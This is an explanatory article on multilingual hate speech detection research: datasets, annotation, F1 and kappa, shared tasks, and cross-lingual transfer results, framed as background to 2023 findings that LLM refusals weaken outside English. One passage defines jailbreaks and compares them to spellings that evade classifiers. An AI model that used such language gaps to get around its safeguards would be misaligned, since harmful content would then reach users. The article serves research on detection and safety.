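# Multilingual hate speech detection and content moderation research before the 2023 language model jailbreak findings

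## What hate speech detection, content moderation and safety training are

Hate speech detection is a branch of natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Its researchers build software that recognises abuse of social groups in written posts. Social media companies use this software in content moderation, which means deciding whether to remove, limit or keep what users post. From about 2018, researchers extended this work from English to other languages and measured how much worse the software performed in them. In October 2023, several papers reported a similar weakness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models trained to decline harmful requests did so less reliably outside English. How far the earlier research anticipated this finding depends on how similar the two kinds of system are and on what each group of researchers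 counted as a failure.

### Hate speech and toxicity

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of English tests for hate speech detectors, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. It defines protected groups by characteristics such as race, religion, disability, gender identity and sexual orientation, which it takes from British, American and EU law.

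Toxicity is a broader label than hate speech. Perspective, a free comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, popularised one version of it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and "identity attack", which is the closest of these to hate speech. It is scheduled to end on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

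The *HateCheck* test post "F\*cking hell, what a day" contains profanity, so a broad toxicity label fits it, but it attacks nobody and is not hate speech. A sentence saying that an ethnic group belongs in a zoo is plainly hateful, but a crude filter would miss it because it contains no rude words. Replies that argue against hate are even harder to classify. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examined replies in hateful Reddit forums and found that those identified by software as counter speech scored about 88% higher on toxicity than replies that were neither hate nor counter speech. The result barely changed after the researchers removed quoted text and replaced common slurs, so the rudeness apparently came mostly from the repliers' own words.

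Researchers define hate speech differently. *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (Jiang and Zubiaga, 2024), a survey of 67 papers, reserves the term for language that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, which is a narrower definition than the one in *HateCheck*. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) treats hate speech as one of three parts of toxicity, alongside abusive language and sexual harassment. Of the 82 datasets that Jiang and Zubiaga catalogued, about a third covered offensiveness and another third hate speech. If a classifier does well on an English dataset and badly on a Hindi one, the cause may be the difference in language, or the two teams of annotators may have followed different definitions.

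### How a platform uses a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns a text to a category, here hateful or not hateful. Researchers build one by collecting posts, having people label them, and adjusting the model until its output matches the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model never receives the written policy the labellers followed and has to infer it from the labelled examples. If the examples lack a dialect or a local slur, the classifier has little basis for judging posts that contain them. Its output is usually a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a post counts as hateful. Lowering the threshold leads to more over-flagging (harmless posts marked as harmful), while raising it leads to more under-flagging (harmful posts missed).

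On a large platform, the classifier is one part of a longer process. Meta says that on Facebook and Instagram, software checks each new post against the rules and acts alone in clear cases. Posts with an unclear tone or complex language go to a human reviewer. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a racial slur, which one person uses as an insult and another as a form of self-empowerment. Users can also report posts, and software settles some of those reports too. Severity, speed of spread and the likelihood of a violation determine which posts reviewers take first. Their decisions then become training data for the software. A language with few reviewers therefore seems likely to have a less well-trained classifier too, although Meta does not draw that conclusion.

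Moderation has shifted towards software. Meta announced in *How We Review Content* (2020) that automated systems would review content first for all types of violation. By October 2023, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, more than 90% of the content it acted on was found by its technology before any user reported it, for most categories. That percentage counts only content Meta acted on, so it leaves out hateful posts that neither software nor users caught. In March 2026, Meta (2026) said that newer AI systems could work in the languages of 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages before, and that it would rely less on outside contractors for review. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models.

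### Counting a classifier's errors

Suppose 20 of 100 posts are hateful, and a classifier flags 24 posts, 12 hateful and 12 harmless. It misses 8 hateful posts and correctly leaves the other 68 harmless posts unflagged.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 12/24 or 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged, here 12/20 or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.55, and it falls towards zero if either one does. F1 for the "not hateful" category is calculated the same way. Of the 76 unflagged posts, 68 were harmless (precision 0.89), and of the 80 harmless posts, 68 were unflagged (recall 0.85), so F1 is 0.87. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.71. Many papers report it multiplied by 100.

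The classifier's accuracy, the share of all posts it sorted correctly, is 80%. But a program that flags nothing would also sort about 80% of them correctly.

| | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Accuracy | F1, hateful | F1, not hateful | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier above | 8 | 12 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| A program that flags nothing | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
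| The same classifier, higher threshold | 12 | 4 | 84% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The useless program gets a low macro-F1 because the measure gives the small hateful category as much weight as the large harmless one. But macro-F1 can hide a change in the kind of errors a classifier makes. In the last row, a higher threshold leaves 50% more hateful posts on the site and cuts the number of harmless posts wrongly flagged by two thirds, yet macro-F1 hardly changes. Two languages can therefore have the same score even if speakers of one see more abuse and speakers of the other have more harmless posts removed.

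Precision also depends on the share of posts that are hateful, which is far higher in research datasets than in ordinary traffic. For *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues trained models on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese datasets in which between 31% and 42% of posts were hateful. If the first classifier in the table kept the same error rates on 10,000 posts of which 100 were hateful, it would catch 60 of the hateful posts and wrongly flag 1,485 harmless ones, and its precision would drop from 0.50 to about 0.04. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision on Facebook at around 91%, meaning that roughly nine actions in a hundred were mistakes. That figure is a worldwide average across policies and doesn't measure recall.

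### Multilingual models and zero-shot transfer

Labelled posts are expensive, and most languages have few or none. Cross-lingual transfer offered a way around this by training a classifier on labelled data in one language, usually English, and using it in another. In the zero-shot case, the model gets no labelled examples of the task in the second language. In Jiang and Zubiaga's notation, the model trains only on the source-language texts X<sub>s</sub> and their labels Y<sub>s</sub>, then predicts labels for the target-language texts X<sub>t</sub>.

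Multilingual BERT (mBERT), a new kind of model that Google released in 2018, made this look practical. Google pretrained it on the Wikipedias of 104 languages by hiding words in the text and adjusting the model until it could fill them in, which requires no labels. A second, much smaller stage of training, called fine-tuning, then adapts the model to a task. The training data did not mark which language a text was in or which sentences were translations of each other. Even so, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found that a version fine-tuned to mark parts of speech in Urdu did the same in Hindi with 91% accuracy, although the two languages use different scripts. They suggested that items common to all languages, such as numbers and web addresses, make the model's internal representations of different languages more similar. Wu and Dredze (2019),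 in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested mBERT on five tasks across 39 languages and found it competitive with the best published methods for zero-shot transfer.

Some results from the same experiments were poor. A model trained to label parts of speech in English was only 49% accurate in Japanese, which Pires and colleagues attributed to the difference in word order. On text that mixed Hindi and English, a model trained on the two languages separately scored 87% when the Hindi words were in their own script and 50% when they were in Latin letters. The lower score matters for social media, where people often type Hindi in Latin letters.

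Facebook's AI laboratory released XLM-R in November 2019. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained it on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages instead of on Wikipedia. Their main test measured how well the model could tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in 15 languages, after fine-tuning only in English. Average accuracy rose from 66.3% for mBERT to 80.9%. Swahili rose from 50.4% to 73.9% and Urdu from 58.0% to 73.8%, but both remained about 15 points below English, at 89.1%. The amount of training text was also uneven, with about 301 gibibytes of English, 0.3 of Hausa and 0.1 of Oromo. Conneau and colleagues also described a "curse of multilinguality". In a model of fixed size, adding languages at first improves results for the smaller ones, but adding more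 eventually lowers accuracy overall. In one comparison, going from 7 languages to 100 cut average accuracy from 71.8% to 67.7%.

A team could now hope to label hateful posts only in English and obtain a detector that worked in a hundred languages. But none of these tests involved hate speech. Urdu and Hindi both have nouns, but there is less reason to expect an insult in one language to be an insult in another.

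### High-resource and low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or little labelled data, however many people speak it. The usual reference, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts nearly 2,500 languages by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for unlabelled text.

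| Class | What the language has | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no data of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Much unlabelled text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
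| 4 | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Large amounts of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The number of speakers explains little of this. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers; the first had 2 million Wikipedia articles and the second 5,500. Transfer promised most for class 3 languages, because a model can pretrain on their plentiful text and learn the task from labeled English data. Class 0 languages have no text to pretrain on, and Joshi and colleagues expected the new methods to leave them further behind. Two years later, *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) still found language resources concentrated on institutional languages with many speakers.

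The classes are only a rough guide to hate speech research because they are based on datasets for every purpose. A class 4 language may have no dataset of labelled hateful posts, while a class 2 language may have a good one because one research group built it.

### Safety training and how it differs from a filter

A large language model writes text in reply to requests, and after pretraining alone it will often write something harmful if a user asks. Safety training is further training that teaches it to decline. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the main steps. People rank alternative replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI instructed its raters to favour refusals for certain kinds of request, so refusals scored highly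 for those requests. An additional classifier rewarded appropriate refusals, and OpenAI could also reward the model for answering requests known to be safe. The report describes the model as still "quite brittle" after this training.

Refusal has since become less absolute. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is, and a partial answer that stays within the rules can score higher than a bare refusal. The models in the 2023 studies predate this change.

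If a user asks a chatbot for a leaflet that abuses a religious minority, a filter can block the request before it reaches the model or the leaflet after the model writes it. The filter classifies existing text, and its operator can replace it or adjust its threshold without changing the model. Safety training changes the model itself to make it decline such requests. Researchers test a filter by comparing its labels with human labels on a fixed set of posts, but they test safety training by sending the model requests and judging whether its responses help with the harm. Complying with a harmful request corresponds roughly to under-flagging, and refusing a harmless one to over-flagging. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it was trained to decline. It most closely resembles the altered spellings some users use to evade a platform's classifier.

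Content moderation and safety training overlap in practice. GPT-4's safety training used a classifier to provide rewards, and OpenAI also uses classifiers to check its trained models' inputs and outputs. When a chatbot answers a harmful request in Zulu, its safety training, the classifiers checking it, or both may therefore have failed. Both learn from examples, so a shortage of examples in a language could plausibly weaken either one.

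The two lines of research began within a few years of each other. The first multilingual shared tasks, competitions in which many teams build classifiers for the same dataset, took place between 2018 and 2020. They paired English with Hindi, Italian, Spanish and German, and later added Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish. In 2021, the Facebook Papers, internal documents that a former employee disclosed, revealed how the company viewed its own language gaps. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the papers on multilingual jailbreaks followed that October.

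## Labelled data and shared tasks in many languages

By the end of 2022, researchers had published labelled datasets of hateful or offensive posts in about thirty languages. Almost everything later learned about classifiers for languages other than English depends on these datasets, so how researchers chose and labelled the posts limits what can be concluded from later results.

### How researchers build a dataset

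Hateful posts are rare in ordinary traffic, which makes them hard to find. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets of abusive text and estimated that abuse makes up less than 1% of what people post. So most teams search for posts that are likely to be abusive, usually with a list of slurs or hashtags, and sometimes by collecting posts from particular accounts or from the days after a news event. In the 63 datasets, 36.7% of posts were abusive on average.

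The team then writes guidelines that tell annotators what counts as hate speech. Of the 63 datasets, 16 came with detailed guidelines, 20 had a short summary, and 27 had none. For one Portuguese dataset, annotators were asked whether each tweet was hateful in their own opinion. Most guidelines had no explicit rule about the writer's intent. Irony also makes labelling harder, and one Italian team found it in 11% of hateful tweets.

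Experts or trained workers labelled 28 of the datasets, and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, labelled 21. The "experts" ranged from undergraduates with a little training to researchers with doctorates on prejudice. Vidgen and Derczynski found detailed information about the annotators for just 12 datasets, 4 of them in English.

Usually several people label the same post and the majority decides. Researchers report how well the annotators agree as kappa, which discounts matches that would happen by chance:

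κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of posts on which the annotators agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 10% of posts hateful. They would agree on 82% of posts by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Vidgen and Derczynski found that agreement on abuse was often low, particularly with more than two categories. When agreement is low, part of a classifier's measured error comes from annotators' disagreement about the right label.

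### The shared tasks of 2018 to 2020

In a shared task, the organisers release labelled posts for training and a further set of test posts whose labels they keep back. Teams submit their predictions for the test posts, and the organisers score and rank them, often by macro-F1. The data usually stay in use for years afterwards as a benchmark. Jiang and Zubiaga list 24 such competitions on offensive language between 2018 and 2023, including these:

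| Task | Languages | What annotators looked for | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval 2018 | German | Offensive language | 20 |
| HaSpeeDe, EVALITA 2018 | Italian | Hate speech | 9 |
| AMI, EVALITA 2018 | Italian, English | Misogyny | 16 |
| HatEval 2019 | English, Spanish | Hate speech against immigrants and women | 74 |
| HASOC 2019 | English, German, Hindi | Hate speech and offensive language | 37 |
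| OffensEval 2020 | Arabic, Danish, English, Greek, Turkish | Offensive language | 145 |

GermEval 2018 used 8,541 German tweets. Its organisers divided offensive tweets into insult, profanity and abuse (Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues, 2022). An attack on one politician's intelligence, for example, was an insult, and swearing without an attack was profanity. Abuse meant treating someone as a representative of a group and attributing bad qualities to all its members, which is close to *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech. The main subtask merged all three categories into "offensive", so a team could do well on it by detecting insults and swear words.

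EVALITA, a campaign for testing Italian language technology, ran two tasks in the same year. HaSpeeDe covered hate speech against immigrants and Muslims in a few thousand Facebook and Twitter posts. AMI covered misogyny in English and Italian tweets.

HatEval applied one definition of hate speech to 19,600 tweets in two languages. Patti (2018), in *Call for Participation SemEval 2019 Task 5*, defined it as communication that disparages a person or group because of a characteristic such as race, gender or religion. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, describe a main subtask of classifying tweets as hateful or not, and a finer one of identifying whether a hateful tweet was aggressive and whether it targeted an individual or a group. Debora Nozza, one of the organisers, later used the HatEval and EVALITA data to test transfer between languages.

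HASOC brought in Indian languages. Its first round in 2019 had 17,657 posts in English, German and Hindi from Twitter and Facebook. It then ran every year until 2023, adding Tamil and Malayalam in 2020 and Marathi in 2021.

### OffensEval 2020 and what its scores measure

OffensEval 2020 looks like the best basis for comparing languages, because its organisers used one labelling scheme for all five. Annotators first decided whether a post was offensive, which included any profanity, insult or threat. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, report these figures:

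| Language | Training posts | Test posts | Offensive share of test posts | Agreement (kappa) | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,089,140 | 3,897 | 28% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Arabic | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Greek | 8,743 | 1,544 | 28% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 31,756 | 3,528 | 20% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Danish | 2,961 | 329 | 12% | – | 0.81 |

The five datasets were collected in quite different ways, so the last column does not reliably rank the languages by difficulty. The Arabic team kept only tweets with at least two vocative particles, words like the "O" in "O coward", which are common in Arabic insults. The Greek team searched for hashtags about television and politics, for pejorative terms and for the phrase "you are". Half of the Danish comments came from a search seeded with abusive words, and the Danish annotators were all men aged 25 to 40. The Turkish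 team sampled evenly from Twitter, filtering only for very common Turkish words, and did not search for offensive tweets.

OffensEval classed about a fifth of its Turkish tweets as offensive, far above Vidgen and Derczynski's estimate of less than 1% for abuse. The difference is probably due mostly to definitions, since OffensEval counted even an isolated swear word as offensive.

The English score needs the most caution. Nine million tweets were too many to label by hand, so the organisers used four models trained on a smaller set with human labels. For the test set, people checked the tweets that the models had marked as offensive, but nobody checked the 2,500 added tweets that the models had marked as harmless. Nearly two thirds of the English test labels therefore came from the models alone. The high score partly measures how well newer models reproduce the labels of slightly older ones.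 The top 59 teams finished within about two points of each other. The agreement figure of 0.99 comes from a small sample of tweets that the models had already marked as offensive.

The Danish result has a different weakness in that its test set contained only 41 offensive posts, so each one missed lowers recall by more than two percentage points.

The OffensEval scores are also a poor measure of how well systems detected hate speech specifically. Two further levels of the labelling scheme recorded whether an offensive post had a target and whether the target was an individual, a group or something else, but only the English data had these labels. Of the 850 English test tweets with a target, 190 attacked a group. The labels in the other four languages did not distinguish attacks on groups from ordinary swearing.

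Participation was uneven too. Of the 145 teams, 96 entered for only one language and 6 for all five. English drew more than twice as many teams as Greek.

### Coverage by 2022 and what was missing

English accounted for 25 of the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski found in early 2020. Arabic had six, Italian five, and German and mixed Hindi-English four each. They found none in Russian, Persian, Dutch or Finnish. Twitter supplied posts for 39 of the datasets, mainly because it made its data easy to collect. YouTube and Reddit appeared in one each, and none included the Russian network VK or the Chinese network Weibo.

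Jiang and Zubiaga searched for papers in July 2023 and catalogued 82 datasets covering 32 languages from 10 families, which shows how quickly the gaps had narrowed. The languages include Korean, Chinese, Bengali, Urdu, Tamil, Kannada, Telugu, Croatian, Estonian and Russian, although one of the Russian datasets has only 493 tweets. When they counted each language in each dataset as a separate entry, English still made up about 26% of the entries, followed by Hindi at 9% and German at 7%. They describe African languages, Indigenous languages and the smaller languages of Asia as underrepresented. Sixteen of the datasets were not publicly available.

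Their list includes only datasets that cross-lingual papers had used, so it misses some work, such as Amharic and Oromo datasets published by 2022. A Persian dataset of 7,000 tweets from 2020 to 2022 followed in 2024, and Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) use it in *When Does Hate Transfer?*

Counts like these are good evidence of which languages researchers had covered and when, but weak evidence of how well platforms protected people who used those languages. A company may hold labelled posts that it never publishes, and a public dataset may never have been used to train a classifier that anyone deployed. Test scores are also weak evidence of protection, because the test posts come from the same unusual sample as the training posts. Vidgen and Derczynski call nearly all the datasets they reviewed "radically unrepresentative" of the traffic a working classifier would face.

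### How keyword sampling distorts a classifier

Suppose a team collects hateful posts by searching for a slur and collects harmless posts some other way. The slur then appears in nearly all the hateful training posts and very few of the harmless ones, so a classifier can label most of them correctly by treating the slur as proof of hate. It would also score well on the test posts, because they were collected the same way. On a platform, however, it would flag people who quote the slur to object to it and miss hateful posts that do not contain it.

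Keyword searches also miss slurs that are misspelled, sometimes deliberately, and can return posts from very few writers. Research cited by Vidgen and Derczynski found that, in one widely used English dataset, two accounts wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on that data could score well by recognising the writing styles of those three accounts.

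Collecting hateful posts by keyword is harder when a language spans several regions. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, searched for Hausa tweets with hateful and abusive keywords and found that most of the results were harmless. One of the words, *aboki*, means "friend" in northern Nigeria and can be an insult in the south. A keyword list that works in one region may therefore collect many friendly messages in another, and annotators from the wrong region may label them hateful.

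### Labels that do not match

Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for similar sentences in different datasets and found that they often had opposite labels. A sentence saying that Mexicans have enough space in their own countries and don't need "ours" was labelled as hate in an English dataset, but "We don't want any Russians here!" was not labelled as hate in a German one. A vulgar insult to Donald Trump was labelled as hate in one dataset, while one to Angela Merkel was not in another.

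A person who had learned the English labels perfectly would still make mistakes on the German ones, even if they read German well. Labels also conflict within English, where two of the datasets give opposite labels to insults against white people.

Researchers have tried to reconcile datasets with different labels by matching their categories. Bigoulaeva and colleagues paired GermEval's "abuse" label with the "hate" label of a dataset from Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, because the written definitions were similar. Bokaei and colleagues did something similar for 14 languages, keeping each dataset's hate speech label and treating every other category as not hateful. This is sensible, and probably the best anyone can do without relabelling the posts, but it only aligns the category names. It doesn't change the annotators' decisions on borderline posts, and Vidgen and Derczynski point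 out that two teams can apply the same written scheme differently.

### Which countries the posts come from

A dataset labelled "English" or "Arabic" may represent only a few of the places where people speak the language. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 datasets in eight widely spoken languages. By their count, the English share of these datasets fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. For English, Arabic and Spanish, they also worked out where the people who posted the tweets lived, using location tags and the locations in their profiles.

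| Language | Countries that supplied most of the tweets | Examples of underrepresented countries | Share of posts the researchers could locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | United States, United Kingdom | India, Nigeria, Pakistan | 8% |
| Arabic | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq | 52% |
| Spanish | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru | 27% |

The English finding is based on a small part of the data, and people in some countries may be more willing to share their location. Still, the national shares in the English datasets correlate almost perfectly with those of English-speaking Twitter users (0.99), so much of the imbalance probably comes from Twitter. For Arabic the correlation is only 0.21, mostly because a 2023 dataset of 403,688 tweets from users in Jordanian cities makes up about 84% of all the Arabic posts in the survey.

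The same word can be hateful in one country and neutral in another. "Paki" is an ordinary abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. The Spanish verb *fregar* can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador. A classifier trained mostly on posts from Britain or Spain would tend to over-flag these words elsewhere and to miss abuse of groups that rarely appear in its training data, such as the Fulani, a frequent target in Nigeria.

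The annotators may come from a different place than the posts. Tonneau and colleagues found that about two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets reported the origins of both, and in those datasets the origins overlapped at least partly. None of the English datasets reported both. In one large English dataset, 48% of the crowdworkers were from Venezuela. These findings weaken the usual assumption that English is well understood and can serve as the baseline for other languages.

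### The extension to African languages

*AfriHate* is the largest attempt so far to address the shortage of labelled data in African languages. Muhammad and colleagues collected tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Somali, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Annotators marked each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral.

Most steps that are routine in English needed a workaround. Twitter's data service couldn't filter tweets by language for most of the 15 languages, so the team searched by place and keyword and built its own software to recognise them. Existing lists of slurs were short, so the team asked native speakers and social media influencers for words, and the influencers' followers sent in more through an anonymous form. The usual crowdwork sites had no annotators for these languages, so the team recruited and trained native speakers and put another native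 speaker in charge of quality for each language.

Agreement ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. These values are not comparable with those from OffensEval because Muhammad and colleagues used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, however common each category is. For the two annotators in the earlier example, who matched on 90% of posts, this version would give 0.80 instead of 0.44. Annotators in some languages, including Zulu, had also picked out likely hateful or abusive tweets in advance, which the team thinks raised agreement.

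Unlike *HateCheck*, *AfriHate* defines hate to include politics among the characteristics that can make an attack hateful. In its Tigrinya data, politics accounts for about three quarters of the target labels.

The number of hateful tweets ranges from 3,974 in Swahili to about 150 each in Yoruba and Zulu. Muhammad and colleagues trained one model on all 15 languages, and in a single run its macro-F1 ranged from 0.59 for Yoruba to about 0.90 for Swahili. The low Yoruba average came from hateful tweets, where F1 was 0.12, compared with 0.84 for abusive tweets and 0.82 for neutral ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given 20 labelled examples in its prompt, reached 0.53 on hateful Yoruba tweets. A shortage of examples can't fully explain the trained model's low score on these tweets, since it reached 0.80 on hateful tweets in Zulu with about as few examples.

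Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models trained on their data to remove posts automatically. They consider the risk of flagging harmless posts too high, and want native or near-native speakers involved in any system built on the data.

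## Experiments that train a classifier in one language and test it in another

Researchers measured how much performance a classifier loses in cross-lingual transfer by comparing it with one trained on posts in the test language. Both models classify the same test posts, so the gap between their scores is more informative than either score alone. Some of the gap can still come from annotators following different rules in the two languages.

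### The first results, 2019 to 2020

Pamungkas and Patti (2019), in *Cross-domain and Cross-lingual Abusive Language Detection*, ran one of the first systematic tests, using datasets in English, Spanish, Italian and German. They trained one classifier on posts translated with Google Translate. A more complex system used both the original and the translation of every post, and one version of it added HurtLex, a list of hurtful words in 53 languages expanded from a linguist's collection of 1,082 Italian words. For tweets about women, the reported F1 scores cover only the misogynous category.

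| Trained on | Tested on | Best transferred F1 | In-language F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | English | 0.635 | 0.662 |
| Italian | English | 0.635 | 0.662 |
| English | Spanish | 0.687 | 0.760 |
| Italian | Spanish | 0.637 | 0.760 |
| Spanish | Italian | 0.660 | 0.854 |
| English | Italian | 0.497 | 0.854 |

Performance dropped very little in transfer into English, partly because the model trained and tested in English was itself weak, but it dropped a great deal in transfer from English into Italian. Without the double reading and the word list, a neural network trained on translated English tweets found only 13% of the misogynous Italian tweets.

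Translation errors probably explain part of this. Google Translate left the insult "skank" in English when translating into Italian, and it translated "hoe", used as an insult to women, into the Spanish word for the garden tool. "Skank" occurs 134 times in the English tweets and "hoe" 292 times, and these words are often the best clue that a tweet is misogynous.

Stappen, Brunn and Schuller (2020), in *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Utilising Frozen Transformer Language Models*, used the English and Spanish tweets from HatEval, which share one definition of hate speech. They trained a small classifier on top of XLM, a multilingual model whose pretraining included pairs of translated sentences, and left XLM itself unchanged. The system reached an F1 of 0.534 on Spanish when trained on English, compared with 0.697 when trained on Spanish. Adding 1% of the training posts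 in the test language raised F1 scores by almost 0.05. Stappen and colleagues called the zero-shot results mixed and the benefit of a few native examples evident.

In *Multilingual Offensive Language Identification with Cross-lingual Embeddings*, Ranasinghe and Zampieri (2020) trained XLM-R on 14,100 English tweets labelled as offensive or not, then on labelled posts in the test language. Adding the English stage raised macro-F1 from 0.814 to 0.842 in Bengali, from 0.806 to 0.857 in Hindi and from 0.722 to 0.751 in Spanish. All three results beat the best entries in the competitions that had supplied the data. Their follow-up, *Multilingual Offensive Language Identification for Low-resource Languages* (2021), reported 0.853 for Danish and 0.870 for Greek.

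The Bengali, Hindi and Spanish datasets each held between 4,000 and 8,000 labelled posts, so the model had plenty of examples in the target language. English data improved a detector that would have worked fairly well without it. That is useful, but it isn't evidence for zero-shot transfer and doesn't help a language with no labelled posts.

In *Deep Learning Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Aluru, Mathew and colleagues (2020) tested transfer across nine languages and 16 datasets. In their zero-shot setting, they trained a model on eight of the languages and tested it on the ninth. One of their two systems applied a simple statistical classifier to the output of LASER, a Facebook tool that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that translations of the same sentence get similar lists. In Portuguese it reached a macro-F1 of 0.657, close to the best in-language score of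 0.694. Aluru and colleagues singled out Portuguese and Italian as good results, but the Italian score of 0.686 was 14 points below the in-language model. The gaps in Indonesian, Spanish and German were between 18 and 23 points even for the better of the two systems.

The other system tested by Aluru and colleagues, mBERT, scored only 0.268 in Spanish and 0.073 in Polish. A program that flagged every post would score about 0.25 on the Spanish data and 0.06 on the Polish, so mBERT was probably labeling nearly every post as hateful. Aluru and colleagues had made the task easier by keeping only hate speech and normal posts and discarding those with labels such as "offensive" or "abusive". That removed many of the rude but harmless posts that a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

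### Why transfer failed for hate against women

In *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Nozza (2021) tested hate against women and hate against immigrants separately, whereas Stappen and colleagues had tested them together. She fine-tuned mBERT on posts about one target in English, Italian or Spanish and tested it in all three languages. The English and Spanish tweets came from HatEval and the Italian posts from AMI and HaSpeeDe. All three competitions used the same definitions and collected posts in similar ways, so conflicting labels are less likely to explain the results than in most transfer experiments. The table gives macro-F1 on the Italian and Spanish tests.

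| Trained on | Women, Italian | Women, Spanish | Immigrants, Italian | Immigrants, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.449 | 0.546 | 0.590 | 0.633 |
| Italian | 0.808 | 0.463 | 0.777 | 0.666 |
| Spanish | 0.337 | 0.839 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

In detecting hate against women, the English-trained model scored 36 points lower than the Italian-trained model on Italian and 29 points lower than the Spanish-trained model on Spanish. In detecting hate against immigrants, it scored 19 points lower than the Italian-trained model on Italian but matched the Spanish-trained model on Spanish. The Italian-trained model did slightly better than the Spanish-trained one on that Spanish test.

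To find the cause, Nozza used a technique that estimates how much each word or phrase pushes a model towards one label. In one harmless Italian tweet, the writer asks how the hell anyone can break a washing machine and swears with *porca puttana*. The phrase literally means something like "pig slut", but Italians use it as a general curse that isn't aimed at anyone. The model trained on Italian had learned this usage, and the phrase pushed it towards the harmless label. A model trained on English and Spanish relied on the literal meaning of the separate words and labelled the tweet misogynous.

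English speakers rarely use an insult to women as a mere exclamation in this way, so English training posts contain few examples of the harmless use. Nozza found *porca puttana* or a similar phrase, *porca troia*, in 294 of the 1,000 Italian test tweets. The Italian-trained model labelled 291 of them correctly (99%), and a zero-shot model only 9 (3%). *Porca puttana* alone appeared in 276 tweets, none of them misogynous, and the zero-shot model got every one wrong. By Pamungkas and Patti's count, 47% of the Italian dataset is misogynous, so those 276 tweets are probably about half of the harmless ones in the test.

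The Spanish evidence is weaker. The word *puta*, which can be an insult to a woman or an expression of surprise, appeared in 627 of the 799 Spanish test tweets. The zero-shot model classified 58% of these tweets correctly, and the Spanish-trained model 82%. Even a model trained on Spanish examples often has to rely on context to distinguish the two uses.

In the first of two checks on the explanation, Nozza repeated the training on data without the taboo expressions. The English-trained model's score on Italian rose from 0.449 to 0.662, and the Spanish-trained model's rose from 0.337 to 0.627. But the Italian-trained model's score on Spanish rose only from 0.463 to 0.479. The swearing therefore explains much of the failure on Italian but much less of the failure on Spanish.

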